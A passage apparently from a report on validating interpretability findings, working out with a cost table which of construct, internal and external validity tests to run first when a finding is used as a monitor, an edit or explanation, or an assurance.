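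The comparison reverses for an assurance, where the main danger is that the name is wrong. Expected harm is 5 if testing stops after the construct and internal tests, and 41 if it stops after the external test.

A team that might have to stop early should therefore consider how much expected harm each test removes per unit of cost, which is the probability of failure times the harm, divided by the cost. With the external test back at 10 units, the figures are:

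| Use | Construct | Internal | External | Test to run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2 | 1 | 5 | External |
| Edit or explanation | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | Internal |
| Assurance | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | Construct |

If a team may be interrupted, its most useful first test of the monitor is the one that addresses the most dangerous error, so that this error has been dealt with if the work stops early. A team sure of finishing would leave that test until last, because it takes the most work and an easier test might rule out the claim first.

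The harms in this example put numbers on the judgements about each use, so the first test unsurprisingly varies. The size of the harms needed to put each test first is more informative. For an assurance, construct validity comes first even if all three errors are equally harmful, because the test takes little effort and misnamed directions are common. For an edit or explanation, internal validity comes first only if an internal error does more than 20 units of harm, or twice as much as either of the others. For a monitor, external validity comes first only if an external error does more than four times as much harm as the others, because the test takes so much effort. If labelled data from deployment reduced that effort to 1 unit, external validity would come first even with equal harms.
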